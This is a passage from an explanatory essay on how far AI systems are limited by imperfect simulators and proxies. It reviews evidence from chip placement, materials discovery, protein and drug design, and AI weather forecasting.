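AlphaChip could fall short of human experts for two reasons. It might be bad at finding layouts with a low proxy cost, or those layouts might not make good chips. More training or a better algorithm could fix the first problem but not the second.

Cheng and colleagues found that annealing reached the lowest proxy cost of any method in six of nine cases, so AlphaChip was often the weaker optimiser even on the measure it was trained on. However, AlphaChip beat annealing on the largest design in all three technologies.

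The proxy itself was the bigger problem. The table shows the results for BlackParrot, a four-core processor, in 45-nanometre technology, ordered by proxy cost.

| Method | Proxy cost | Total lateness (ns) | Worst lateness (ps) | Routed wire (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 3,013 | 230 | 28.9 |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 1,487 | 230 | 33.2 |
| Commercial placer (Cadence) | 1.024 | 356 | 144 | 23.1 |
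| AlphaChip, from scratch | 1.057 | 1,203 | 205 | 47.8 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 868 | 191 | 26.9 |
| Human experts | 1.263 | 322 | 97 | 25.9 |

The human layout had the worst proxy cost and the best timing, while annealing had the best proxy cost and the worst total lateness. This is an extreme case. In the 7-nanometre version of the same design, annealing again had the lowest proxy cost but came third on total lateness. The mismatch arises partly because the proxy penalises congestion that may cause no trouble. In the 7-nanometre versions of the large designs, the human layouts had higher congestion scores than AlphaChip's, but the software could route both about equally well.

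To measure the problem, the team ran 30 AlphaChip layouts of one processor, all with a low proxy cost, through the full design software. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which compares how many pairs of layouts two measures put in the same order with how many they put in opposite orders. The proxy had a correlation of 0.40 with the length of the routed wires, 0.32 with power, 0.09 with total lateness and 0.05 with worst lateness. A correlation of 0.09 means that the proxy picks the layout with less total lateness from a pair about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

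Goldie and colleagues had criticised an earlier version of this test for leaving out layouts with a high proxy cost. The criticism is fair, because a proxy usually looks less accurate when all the options are similar. But a well-trained policy chooses among the low-cost layouts that the test kept. Goldie and colleagues also argue that weak proxies are normal in machine learning, since chatbots learn by predicting the next word, which is a noisy signal too.

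A large enough search can make up for a weak proxy, but a correlation of 0.09 is very weak. If the proxy and the timing are roughly normally distributed, it corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.14. By the selection formula, picking the best of a million layouts with this proxy would improve total lateness by about 0.7 standard deviations, compared with 0.85 for picking the best of three layouts with the full software.

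### Six other methods

Other systems share AlphaChip's problem. In *Benchmarking End-to-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2024) built ChiPBench, a set of 20 open-source circuits, and ran the layouts of six automated methods through a complete design process. They compared the results with those of the standard placer in OpenROAD, a free set of chip-design tools. In the table, the standard placer scores 1.00 on every measure, and lower is better.

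| Method | Estimated wire between macros | Routed wire | Power | Worst lateness | Total lateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireMask-EA | 0.65 | 1.10 | 1.02 | 1.09 | 1.00 |
| ChiPFormer | 0.68 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.36 |
| AutoDMP | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.01 | 1.20 | 1.54 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.84 | 1.10 | 1.06 | 1.12 | 1.31 |
| DREAMPlace | 0.86 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 1.11 | 1.03 |
| MaskPlace | 1.68 | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.01 | 0.98 |

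Five of the six methods beat the standard placer on estimated wire length, by 14 to 35%. All six were worse than the standard placer on power and worst lateness, but AutoDMP's routed wires were 5% shorter and MaskPlace's total lateness was 2% lower. MaskPlace had the best timing of the six methods, despite having by far the longest estimated wires.

A chip can have short wires and still be slow because its speed depends on its slowest signals. On one processor, AutoDMP cut the routed wire by 17% but made the latest signal miss its deadline by twice as much. A method that minimises total wire length values a millimetre saved on any wire equally, whether or not that wire limits the chip's speed. In the published version of their paper, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) note that these methods also tend to neglect how regular the layout is and how data flows through the chip.

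Even as a predictor of wire length, the estimate's accuracy depends on how closely it matches the tools that finish the chip. In *EGGPlacer*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) fixed the macros in 80 cases and used two programs to place the standard cells. The wire length estimated from one program's layout had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the final routed length. The correlation was 0.92 for the program that belonged to the same design process as the router, although the two programs use closely related methods.

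### Testing the simulator at each stage

The full design process has several stages, so a system could train on the results of an intermediate stage instead of a crude proxy. In *PPAPlace*, Chen and Han (2026) measured how much accuracy each stage adds. They made 20 layouts of each of ten ChiPBench circuits by changing the settings of OpenROAD's placer. At each stage, they ranked the layouts by the worst lateness the software calculated and compared that ranking with the final one.

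| Stage | Average rank correlation with final timing | Range across circuits | Hours per layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated wire length | −0.03 | −0.21 to 0.14 | Under 0.01 |
| Timing estimate before clock-tree synthesis | 0.05 | −0.14 to 0.22 | 0.08 |
| After clock-tree synthesis | 0.38 | −0.31 to 0.83 | 0.14 |
| After global routing | 0.86 | 0.78 to 0.94 | 0.20 |
| After detailed routing (full process) | 1 by definition | | 3.7 |

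Wire length was no better than chance at ranking layouts by final timing. The result after clock-tree synthesis ranked them well for some circuits but was misleading for others. Rough routing took only four minutes longer and was reliable on all ten circuits. With 20 layouts per circuit, each circuit's figure is imprecise, but the difference between 0.38 and 0.86 is too large and too consistent to be due to chance.

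Chen and Han then trained a neural network to predict timing from a layout, using 5,000 layouts of ten circuits that they had run as far as global routing. Generating this data took about 63 hours on a machine that ran 16 evaluations at once. Because the network can also calculate how moving each component would change the predicted timing, they could feed these estimates to an existing placement program as it ran.

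After the full design process, the method with the learned objective had 22% less worst lateness and 51% less total lateness than the standard placer on five circuits that its network had not trained on. Three of these circuits were related to circuits in the training data. On the other two, the improvements were 15% and 38%. Re2MaP, a recent method that uses hand-written rules instead of a learned objective, improved on the standard placer by 11% and 39% across all five.

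Chen and Han also separated the effect of the simulator from that of the algorithm by training the same network on results from different stages of the design process. They measured how well it ranked layouts using Kendall's correlation, which was 0.13 with timing estimates from before clock-tree synthesis, 0.16 with results from after it, 0.31 with results from after global routing and 0.34 with results from the full process. Better training data therefore more than doubled the correlation, and most of the gain came with the global routing results, which took 0.2 hours per layout to produce.

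When the learned predictor was used to keep adjusting one finished layout, real timing improved for about 20 steps and then got worse, because the layout had become too different from those in the training data. This is a small-scale example of Goodhart's law. Keeping the layout that the predictor rates best reduces the damage, but the predictor may be wrong about that one too.

These results come from open 45-nanometre technology, and the comparison was with other software. They are strong evidence that the old proxies limited placement systems, but they don't show whether the new method would beat human experts.

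### How much accuracy is worth paying for?

The full process is the most accurate simulator, but not necessarily the best one to search with. Suppose a team has 370 hours of computing to find the layout with the best timing. It can evaluate 100 layouts with the full process, or 1,850 if it stops at global routing. The selection formula multiplies the correlation by the expected largest of N normal draws to give the expected result in standard deviations above the average layout.

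| Evaluate up to | Layouts in 370 hours | Correlation | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing estimate before clock-tree synthesis | 4,625 | 0.05 | 0.2σ |
| Clock-tree synthesis | 2,640 | 0.38 | 1.3σ |
| Global routing | 1,850 | 0.86 | 2.9σ |
| Full process | 100 | 1 | 2.5σ |

Global routing is the best option because it is more than 18 times as fast as the full process and nearly as accurate. With this budget, it would remain the best at any correlation above about 0.74. The two faster options lose far too much accuracy for their extra speed to make up for it.

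A larger budget favors the full process, because each additional layout helps less than the last. On the same assumptions, running the full process would become better than stopping at global routing at around 60,000 hours. At 370 hours, a mixture is better than either alone. Spending 296 hours evaluating 1,480 layouts up to global routing, and the remaining 74 running the best 20 through the full process, gives an expected result of about 3.3σ.

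The calculation treats rank correlations as ordinary correlations and assumes that the errors are normally distributed. Chen and Han measured the 0.86 on typical layouts, and an intensive search could find unusual layouts on which global routing is less reliable. Running the finalists through the full process would expose any layout that only looked good under global routing.

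## What limits AI in designing molecules and materials?

A chip engineer who distrusts a proxy can run the full design software and get a reliable answer within days, but drug designers have no equivalent program. They evaluate a molecule with an approximate energy calculation, a docking score, tests in cells, tests in animals, and finally trials in people, and each step predicts the next imperfectly. New materials go through fewer steps, from a calculated energy to a sample made in a furnace, so it is easier to see where the calculation goes wrong.

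### Calculating the energy

The energy of the electrons largely determines whether a drug binds to its target or a crystal holds together. The Schrödinger equation gives this energy, but the computing time needed to solve it exactly grows exponentially with the number of electrons. Most chemists therefore use density functional theory (DFT), which replaces the full description of the electrons with their density at each point in space. DFT's computing time grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons. *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that DFT would be exact if anyone knew one component of the energy, the exchange-correlation functional. Nobody knows it, so chemists choose among hundreds of approximations, and more computing time does not shrink the error these introduce. *Molecular Implementation of the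 Machine-Learned Skala Exchange-Correlation Functional in CP2K through GauXC* (2026) calls the approximate functional the "principal uncontrolled approximation" in practical simulations.

Predicting experimental results reliably usually requires energy errors below about 1 kilocalorie per mole. Small errors matter because binding strength depends exponentially on energy. At room temperature, an error of 1 kilocalorie per mole in binding energy changes the predicted strength by a factor of about five, and an error of 2.8 kilocalories per mole changes it by a factor of more than 100.

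The figure of 2.8 is the average error of Skala, a functional that Luise and colleagues at Microsoft trained with deep learning, on a standard set of chemical problems. The average gives extra weight to reactions with small energies, so it is not the error to expect in any one calculation. Skala is more accurate than the leading hybrid functionals, which take more computation to run. The team trained it on about 400,000 energy differences from methods that need far more computation than DFT, and its accuracy improved as they added data. Skala still relies on an older formula for dispersion, the weak long-range attraction that helps hold a drug in its target.

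Other teams have produced far more data of lower quality. Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues (2025) released more than 140 million DFT calculations covering 83 elements in *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models*, and *Zatom-2* (2026) describes a dataset of about 118 million for materials. A neural network trained on such data can imitate DFT with a tiny fraction of the computation. But Luise and colleagues point out that it also reproduces DFT's errors, so it speeds up the search without making the score more accurate. Skala's much smaller dataset does improve the score.

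### GNoME's crystals

Even a crystal with low energy is unstable if some mixture of other compounds made from the same atoms has a lower energy, because the crystal will tend to break up into them. Researchers call the set of compounds for which no such mixture exists the convex hull. Discovering a new compound can remove an old one from the hull.

Google DeepMind's GNoME searched for crystals on the hull (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023, *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*). The researchers generated more than a billion candidates by modifying known crystals. A neural network selected the promising ones, DFT was used to calculate their energies, and the network was retrained on the results. Over six rounds, the share of selected crystals that were stable according to DFT rose from under 6% to over 80%. The search found 2.2 million crystals that were stable compared with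 those in earlier databases, of which about 381,000 were still stable when also compared with one another.

By the end, the network's predictions differed from DFT's by about 11 thousandths of an electronvolt (11 meV) per atom, or a quarter of a kilocalorie per mole. The network had learned to reproduce DFT well, but it was still unclear how well DFT matched real crystals. Merchant and colleagues reported that 736 of their structures matched crystals that other scientists had made independently. These matches show that some of the predicted crystals exist, but they don't give a success rate, because nobody counted the failed attempts. When the team recalculated its two- and three-element crystals with a more accurate functional, 84% remained stable.

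Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, examined a database of roughly 385,000 entries and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. They picked ten entries at random and found a known crystal with a matching structure for each. About 11% of the entries contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium.

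Cheetham and Seshadri's most important objection concerns temperature. GNoME's calculations describe crystals at absolute zero, in small repeating units where every atom has a fixed place. In a hot furnace, similar atoms tend to mix at random, because disorder becomes more favourable as the temperature rises. GNoME lists a compound in which terbium and samarium, two nearly identical metals, occupy separate positions. Cheetham and Seshadri expect them to mix, which would make the compound a variant of a known one. The error shows up across the database. The four most common symmetry types in GNoME, which cover 34% of its crystals, all lack a centre of symmetry. Among the 24 most common types of known crystals, only one lacks such a centre, and it covers 1%. A more accurate functional would not fix this, because the calculation leaves out the effect of heat.

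### Making the crystals

In 2023 a team at Berkeley reported that A-Lab, a laboratory where robots mix and heat powders and software interprets the results, had made 41 new compounds from 58 predicted targets in 17 days, or 43 with some human help. Leeman, Liu and colleagues reanalysed all 43 in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that none was new. About two thirds were probably known compounds in which different elements share the same positions in the crystal at random, which A-Lab had mistaken for the ordered versions that had been predicted.

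A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction, in which a powder scatters X-rays in a pattern that depends on its structure. An ordered crystal and a disordered one can give very similar patterns, and Leeman and colleagues judged the automated analysis unreliable. Real experiments can therefore also mislead an AI system if it misinterprets the data. *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance*, published in 2025, describes an automatic check that searched a database of known crystals and found close geometric matches for all 43 products within seconds. Many of these matches had a different element in one position, so not all of them were the same compound as the A-Lab product.

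In their 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and the rest of the Berkeley team acknowledged that the materials were new to their prediction platform but "not necessarily new to science". They re-examined the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 successes, from 57 targets, but found the other four inconclusive. Making 36 compounds in 17 days is still impressive, but it measures how well the laboratory follows and adjusts recipes, and is little evidence of discovery.

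*Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, November 2026) reports a stricter test. The team chose 34 compounds that three large public databases list as stable or nearly so, and tried to make them by melting the ingredients together in an electric arc. Eight formed the predicted structure or a close alternative. Chemists had already reported three of those, and another three were entirely new compounds. The team also collected results from earlier studies, which vary greatly from one study to another.

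| Group | Source of the predictions | Tried | Formed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gautier | One chemical family, own calculations | 16 | 15 |
| Narayan | Sulfides and selenides, own calculations | 15 | 0 |
| Prein | Public database | 16 | 7, six of them already reported |
| A-Lab, corrected | Public database | 57 | 36, counting partly disordered versions |
| Di Gianluca | Three public databases | 34 | 8, three of them already reported |

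Gautier's group chose a family of compounds that chemists understand well. Its six purest products were also at least 130 meV per atom more stable than their competitors, about five times the typical margin of the eight compounds that Di Gianluca and colleagues made. A moderate error in the calculation doesn't change the prediction when the margin is that large. At smaller margins, the disagreements between the databases can change it. Of the 31 compounds that appeared in more than one database, 14 were stable according to one and unstable according to another. For two of them, the databases differed by about 100 meV per atom.

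Disorder caused many of the failures. A neural network trained on known compounds had given 14 of the 34 targets a better than even chance of being disordered. None of the 14 formed as predicted, and nine produced a disordered version instead. Di Gianluca and colleagues then combined three quick checks: a low predicted chance of disorder, stability according to one of the databases, and a structure that holds together when its atoms vibrate. Eleven targets passed all three, and eight of those formed, while none of the other 23 did. They found this rule after seeing the results, so it will probably do less well on new compounds. The test also used only one synthesis method, and some of the failed targets might form by another.

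### Laboratories in the loop

An AI system can also skip the simulator and choose its next experiment from the results of the last. In 2020 a mobile robot at the University of Liverpool ran 688 experiments in eight days to find better mixtures for producing hydrogen from water with light. It found mixtures six times as active as the one it started with. Because the robot measured the hydrogen directly, it could not mistake a poor mixture for a good one the way A-Lab could mistake a known crystal for a new one.

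*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes two other laboratories of this kind that work on different problems. One makes and tests thin films. The other, AlphaFlow, carries out reactions in several steps, where the result of each step affects the next. The survey recommends that each study state whether it is reporting a design, a finished material, a measured property or a confirmed claim, because the results are otherwise hard to compare.

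Robotic laboratories run real experiments, so they avoid simulator error, but they can run only a few. The Liverpool robot ran 86 experiments a day, while GNoME's search covered more than a billion candidates. Robotic laboratories therefore suit problems that need a modest number of quick measurements. They are a poor fit for learning how a drug affects patients, which requires many measurements that are slow to make.

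### AlphaFold and its successors

In predicting protein structure, scientists have replaced a simulator with measurements. For decades, some researchers tried to predict a protein's shape by simulating the physical forces between its atoms. According to DeepMind's 2021 paper *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, this proved very hard even for proteins of moderate size because the simulations need too much computing, a protein's stability depends on its surroundings, and sufficiently accurate models of the physics are hard to build.

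The other group used evidence from evolution. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often goes with a change in the other, even when they are far apart in the sequence. Researchers can compare the same protein across many species to work out which parts are probably in contact. *Starting at Go*, a 2023 essay, explains that machine learning made much better use of this information and of known structures that could serve as templates.

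AlphaFold combined evolutionary evidence with protein structures that biologists had measured. In a 2020 contest on proteins whose structures were not yet public, its median error in backbone position was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. AlphaFold therefore surpassed physics simulators without having a better simulator to learn from.

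Its successors also predict how a protein fits together with other molecules, including drugs. One of them, Boltz-2, also estimates how strongly a molecule binds. Its developers trained it on 1.2 million measured binding values, according to *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026). But these systems are much weaker on unfamiliar proteins. In *MIRAGE* (2026), Boltz-2 succeeded on 66% of cases from familiar protein families. On families with little coverage in the training data, it succeeded on 46% when it had related sequences to compare and on 2% when it did not. Another program, DiffDock-L, fell from 54% to 18%.

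*Pearl* (2025), a paper on a competing model, gives examples of how this happens. For a drug that blocks a stress-hormone receptor, both Pearl and Boltz-2 put the molecule in the right pocket but predicted the wrong shape for it. Biologists had measured many related proteins with drugs in other pockets and only one with a drug in this pocket. For a molecule that blocks an enzyme of the Covid virus, both models put it in the wrong part of the site, where other inhibitors in the training data usually sit. Jeen expects these failures of learned simulators. They matter because drug designers often want a molecule or a pocket that nobody has used before.

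Ordinary docking programs depend less on past examples, but their physics is crude. Most keep the protein rigid and treat the surrounding water very roughly. On CASF-2016, a standard test, AutoDock Vina's scores correlated at about 0.6 with measured binding strength, even though the program was given each molecule's true position, which it would have to find itself in practice.

### Proteins made to order

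AI has made the most obvious progress in designing new proteins that bind to a chosen target. A computer generates many designs, a folding model such as AlphaFold predicts whether each would bind, and a laboratory makes the best ones. BindCraft, a method published in *Nature* in 2025, had laboratory success rates between 10% and 100%, depending on the target. In the same year, the American company Chai Discovery used its model Chai-2 to design antibodies for 52 targets and tested at most 20 designs for each. About 16% of the designs bound, which the company said was more than a hundred times the rate of earlier computational methods. Half the targets had at least one success.

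The folding model acts as the simulator here, and the results depend on which one the designer uses. *Scaling Atomistic Protein Binder Design with Generative Pretraining and Test-Time Compute* (2026) scored the same designs with several folding models. The share that counted as successes changed, partly because the team used the same pass threshold for every model, but the team's main comparison, between two ways of training its generator, came out the same with each.

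A laboratory can check within days or weeks whether a protein binds its target, so designers quickly learn which of their scores to trust. To work as a drug, the protein must also reach the right tissue, stay in the body long enough, avoid harmful side effects, and act on a target that affects the disease.

### From cells to patients

Drug developers first test for these things in cells and animals. According to the 2023 review *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)*, independent laboratories failed to reproduce an estimated 75 to 90% of preclinical results from leading journals, and only about a third of highly cited animal studies translated into randomised trials in people. The problem is worst for the brain. *Quo Vadis translational neuroscience?* (2026) argues that animal models of neurological and psychiatric illness rarely meet the standards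 researchers set for them. *Performance assessment and economic analysis of a human Liver-Chip for predictive toxicology* attributes about 75% of the cost of research and development to failure.

*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) models how drug discovery depends on a test's predictive validity, the correlation between its scores and the outcome in people. The model assumes that scores and outcomes follow a joint normal distribution, as in the selection formula, and that a drug succeeds if its true quality passes a high bar. Over much of the model's range, raising the correlation by 0.1 helps more than screening ten times as many compounds, and sometimes as much as screening a hundred times as many.

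The table shows the chance that a chosen compound would succeed in people, assuming that one compound in 100,000 would.

| Correlation with human outcome | Keep the top 1 in 10,000 | Top 1 in 100,000 | Top 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.06% | 0.11% | 0.18% |
| 0.4 | 0.18% | 0.36% | 0.65% |
| 0.5 | 0.45% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.6 | 1.0% | 2.6% | 5.4% |

If a lab screens 10,000 compounds for each one it chooses, raising the correlation between its test and the outcome the test is meant to predict from 0.3 to 0.4 helps as much as screening a million compounds with the old test. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 helps only as much as a tenfold increase in screening, because extra screening helps most when the test is already good. Scannell and Bosley conclude that there is little point in speeding up a poor test before improving it.

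Several weak tests in a row don't easily replace one good test. In another of their examples, a single test whose results have a correlation of 0.9 with the outcome needs 14 compounds for each success it finds. Three tests with correlations of 0.6, both with the outcome and with one another, need 70. Adding a second test can even make the choice worse if its results correlate closely with the first test's but poorly with outcomes in patients. This is a concern when one folding model's designs are checked with another that learned from the same measured structures.

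Scannell and Bosley's argument was meant to explain why the cost of developing each new drug rose almost a hundredfold after inflation between 1950 and 2010, even though DNA sequencing, chemistry and screening became vastly more efficient. They suggest that the best disease models led to good drugs and then fell out of use, since there is little reason to look for another drug once a cheap one works well. The poor models stayed in use because the diseases they represented remained uncured. This is a hypothesis, and other explanations such as stricter regulation may account for part of the rise.

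*Predictive validity in drug discovery* (Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, 2022) revisits the question with historical cases. In the 1930s, researchers found more antibacterial drugs by testing a few hundred compounds on infected animals than companies did around 2000 by screening some ten million against isolated bacterial proteins. Drugs that attack the hepatitis C virus directly became practical only after scientists learned to make its genetic material copy itself in cultured cells.

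Predictive validity is very hard to measure, though. Very few compounds reach people, and those that do have already passed the earlier tests, so nobody learns how the rejected ones would have done. Even distinguishing a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7 with confidence takes hundreds of compounds. A drug company therefore can't pick the best simulator by comparing each one with reality, as the chip designers could.

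AI can save money even when its scoring model is flawed. In the simulated drug programmes of *DrugGym*, a 2024 testbed, a team with a budget for 200 molecules succeeded 7% of the time without a scoring model. When it scored 20 molecules for every one it tested, it succeeded 73% of the time. But success meant meeting the programme's own targets for a molecule, and the simulation did not test whether the drug would help patients. In *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell told Lubroth that feeding AI data from poor biological models only increases the number of wrong answers per second. He is more hopeful about companies that start with human data or realistic tests and use AI to run them at a larger scale.

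### AI-designed drugs in trials

In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues reviewed clinical trials of drugs that AI had helped discover. In phase I, which mainly tests safety, 21 of 24 drugs succeeded, well above the industry average. In phase II, which tests whether a drug works, four of ten succeeded, which is about average. Ten drugs are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern fits the idea that AI helps most with properties that have good tests, such as whether the body absorbs a molecule, and least with choosing the target.

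Rentosertib, from the company Insilico Medicine, is one of the most advanced AI-designed drugs. The company used AI both to choose the target and to design the molecule. A trial published in 2025 tested it in 71 patients with a fatal lung-scarring disease. Over twelve weeks, the volume of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 on placebo. Those two groups had fewer than 20 patients each, so a larger trial is needed to show whether the benefit is real.

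### Better than which experts?

Human experts can't be sure which drugs will work either. Scannell and colleagues treat the "gut feel" of experienced scientists as another decision tool with its own predictive validity. Scannell told Lubroth that about 90% of projects that do well in animals and cells then fail in people. Human experts picked nearly all of these projects, so an AI system could be better than they are at choosing drugs and still be wrong most of the time.

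It would be difficult to prove that an AI system designs drugs better than experts do. If 10% of the experts' drugs and 20% of the AI system's succeeded, a comparison would need about 200 drugs from each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Testing that many would take years and cost billions. If the AI system's success rate were 15%, the comparison would need nearly 700 drugs from each.

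Superhuman performance is easier to establish where a quick, trusted test exists. AlphaFold counts as superhuman because biologists can check its predictions against measured protein shapes, and no person could predict those shapes nearly as well. AI design of binding proteins is probably superhuman too, since a laboratory can test whether a protein binds and people have no comparable way of designing one by hand.

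For materials, the best result in the table belongs to a group that combined DFT with chemists' knowledge of one family of compounds. The databases used much the same calculations on far more candidates and did much worse. The comparison is uneven because Gautier's group picked familiar ground, while Di Gianluca and colleagues tried compounds from many different chemical systems, some of which had no known three-element compound. But it suggests that experts using the same simulator as a program contribute by often knowing where the simulator is wrong. For instance, they may know that two similar metals will mix. A program that searches a billion crystals for the lowest calculated energy lacks this knowledge unless someone trains it on real crystals.

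## Can an AI system do better than its simulator?

More practice in a flawed simulator cannot correct the simulator's errors, because only real-world data can show where it differs from reality. Engineers can train a system on records of real events, use measurements to correct the simulator, learn a new simulator from data, or let the system keep learning after deployment. Weather forecasting is the best example of how far these methods can go, because forecasters have a good physics simulator, decades of records and a new test every day.

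### Learning from weather records

For more than half a century, meteorologists have forecast the weather by dividing the atmosphere into a grid and solving the equations of motion step by step. The leading simulator of this kind, which belongs to the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), has known flaws. For example, its grid is too coarse to represent a single thunderstorm, so it approximates the effect of storms with simplified rules.

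AI weather models learn from reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather. The software that produces it makes a short forecast with a physics model, compares it with observations from satellites, balloons and weather stations, adjusts the forecast towards them, and starts again from the corrected state. A neural network then learns to predict each state of the atmosphere from the one or two before it. Most AI weather models therefore contain some physics indirectly, as *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* (2026) points out.

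These networks can beat the kind of physics model that helped make their training data because observations correct that data. Suppose a physics model warms the air by 0.2°C too much every six hours. Nothing corrects it during a five-day forecast, so the error grows to about 4°C. In the reanalysis, observations correct the temperature every six hours. If each correction removes half the error, the error settles at 0.2°C. The change from one reconstructed state to the next is then exactly right, so a network that learns these changes doesn't drift. Its five-day forecast would be only 0.2°C too warm.

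*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main scores. Google DeepMind's GraphCast (2023) beat ECMWF's best single physics forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures. Its successor, GenCast, produces an ensemble, a set of slightly different forecasts whose spread indicates how uncertain the weather is. GenCast beat ECMWF's physics ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 measures.

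On July 1, 2025, ECMWF began running its own AI ensemble of 51 forecasts alongside the physics model, and reported gains of up to 20% on measures that include surface temperature (ECMWF, 2025). In *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, the AI ensemble predicted temperatures at weather stations better than the physics ensemble did, but wind speeds less well.

These models still need the physics model to estimate the current weather they start from. When ECMWF prepared an upgrade of its physics model for May 2026, its AI ensemble performed worse when it started from the new version's data. ECMWF therefore trained the AI ensemble further on the new data and released both upgrades on the same day.

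Google DeepMind's newest model learns more directly from observations. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) trained the model on satellite images and measurements from roughly 20,000 weather stations, as well as on reanalysis. At stations kept out of training, the model's short-range temperature forecasts had errors up to 40% smaller than those of ECMWF's physics ensemble. Its upper-atmosphere forecasts were about 5% better than those of the company's previous model, from just over a year earlier. That gives about six more hours of warning at the same accuracy, while physics models have historically gained about a day per decade.

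### Against human forecasters

Hurricane forecasting allows a direct comparison between AI and human experts. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center study the output of many models and issue an official forecast every six hours. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) checked the forecasts for the 2025 season in *Forecast Verification Report*. In the Atlantic, Google DeepMind's model was the only one to predict the paths of storms better than the official forecasts from 12 to 72 hours ahead, and its margin was small. The forecasters had started to use AI models themselves that season, so DeepMind's model was compared with experts who had good tools.

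*The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reported in September that DeepMind's model was again ahead of the official track forecasts in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. In October, conventional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). One storm is weak evidence, but this one fits the results for the two seasons.

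This makes AI slightly superhuman at predicting a hurricane's path. In 2025, forecasters were still better than the models at predicting when a storm would suddenly strengthen. Many AI models underestimate the strength of storms, partly because the coarse grid of the reanalysis smooths out the strongest winds near the centre. DeepMind also trained its hurricane model on measurements of past storms, which contain information that the reanalysis lacks.

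Like AlphaFold, this is a counterexample to the strong version of the simulator claim. It is consistent with the middle version, because the improvement came from observations rather than more computation with the same physics model.

### Record-breaking weather

An AI model that learns from past weather might fail when the weather is more extreme than anything it learned from. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, using local records from 2018 and 2020. These included 162,751 cases of record heat in 2020 alone, though one heatwave can produce many cases by breaking the record in many grid cells and on several days. ECMWF's physics model predicted record heat, cold and wind better than GraphCast and two other AI models at almost all forecast lengths. The AI models' errors also grew steadily with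 the margin by which the weather broke the old record, as if their predictions had an "implicit (soft) cap".

Part of this may come from what the networks learned to predict. Suppose a city has a 30% chance of reaching 42°C tomorrow and a 70% chance of reaching 36°C, and its record is 40°C. A network trained to minimise average squared error would forecast 37.8°C, which is below the record, even if it had learned the odds perfectly. The physics model produces one possible future, so it sometimes predicts the record correctly and sometimes raises a false alarm.

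Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, found that whether AI models or the physics model score better depends on the scoring method. The physics model does best when the score covers only the times when a record occurred, because this ignores its false alarms. AI models generally do better on scores that count both false alarms and misses. The team traced the difference mainly to forecasts that were systematically too high or too low, which forecasters can correct, rather than to a lack of information about which days would be extreme. However, Zhang's earlier study also scored the times when a model forecast a record, and the physics model still did better.

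Ensembles avoid much of this problem because they forecast probabilities. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two of Google DeepMind's ensembles with ECMWF's over land in 2022. The first two columns of numbers give the improvement over ECMWF's ensemble three days ahead. The last column gives the share of heat records that were hotter than every forecast in the ensemble, at lead times from 12 hours to five days.

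| Ensemble | All temperatures | Record heat | Records missed entirely |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 25% | 24% | 9–17% |
| GenCast (AI) | 17% | 21% | 11–21% |
| ECMWF physics, corrected | 14% | 14% | 9–16% |
| ECMWF physics | – | – | 39–45% |

The AI ensembles also beat the physics ensemble at 5,778 weather stations. The results were mixed when Wessel and colleagues used ERA5, ECMWF's main reanalysis, as the ground truth, partly because ERA5 often differs from ECMWF's operational data on where records occurred. The study covers one year and one kind of extreme.

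Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 published studies and concluded, on limited evidence, that physics models still forecast record-breaking weather better than AI models. It remains unclear whether AI can forecast unprecedented cyclones or rainfall. The review also found that AI models often predict atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air that bring heavy rain) that are too small, weak and smooth, a weakness that isn't visible in average errors. One model, Aurora, had low errors on individual variables but was the worst of five AI models at detecting these bands along the US West Coast.

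### Correcting the physics model

The corrected physics forecasts in the table come from a simple residual model. For each place, Wessel and colleagues took two years of old forecasts and fitted

corrected mean = a + b·m + seasonal term, corrected variance = γ + δ·s²,

where m is the average of ECMWF's ensemble and s² its variance. The fitted numbers a, b, γ and δ remove habitual errors, such as forecasts that are always too cool in one valley or too confident everywhere.

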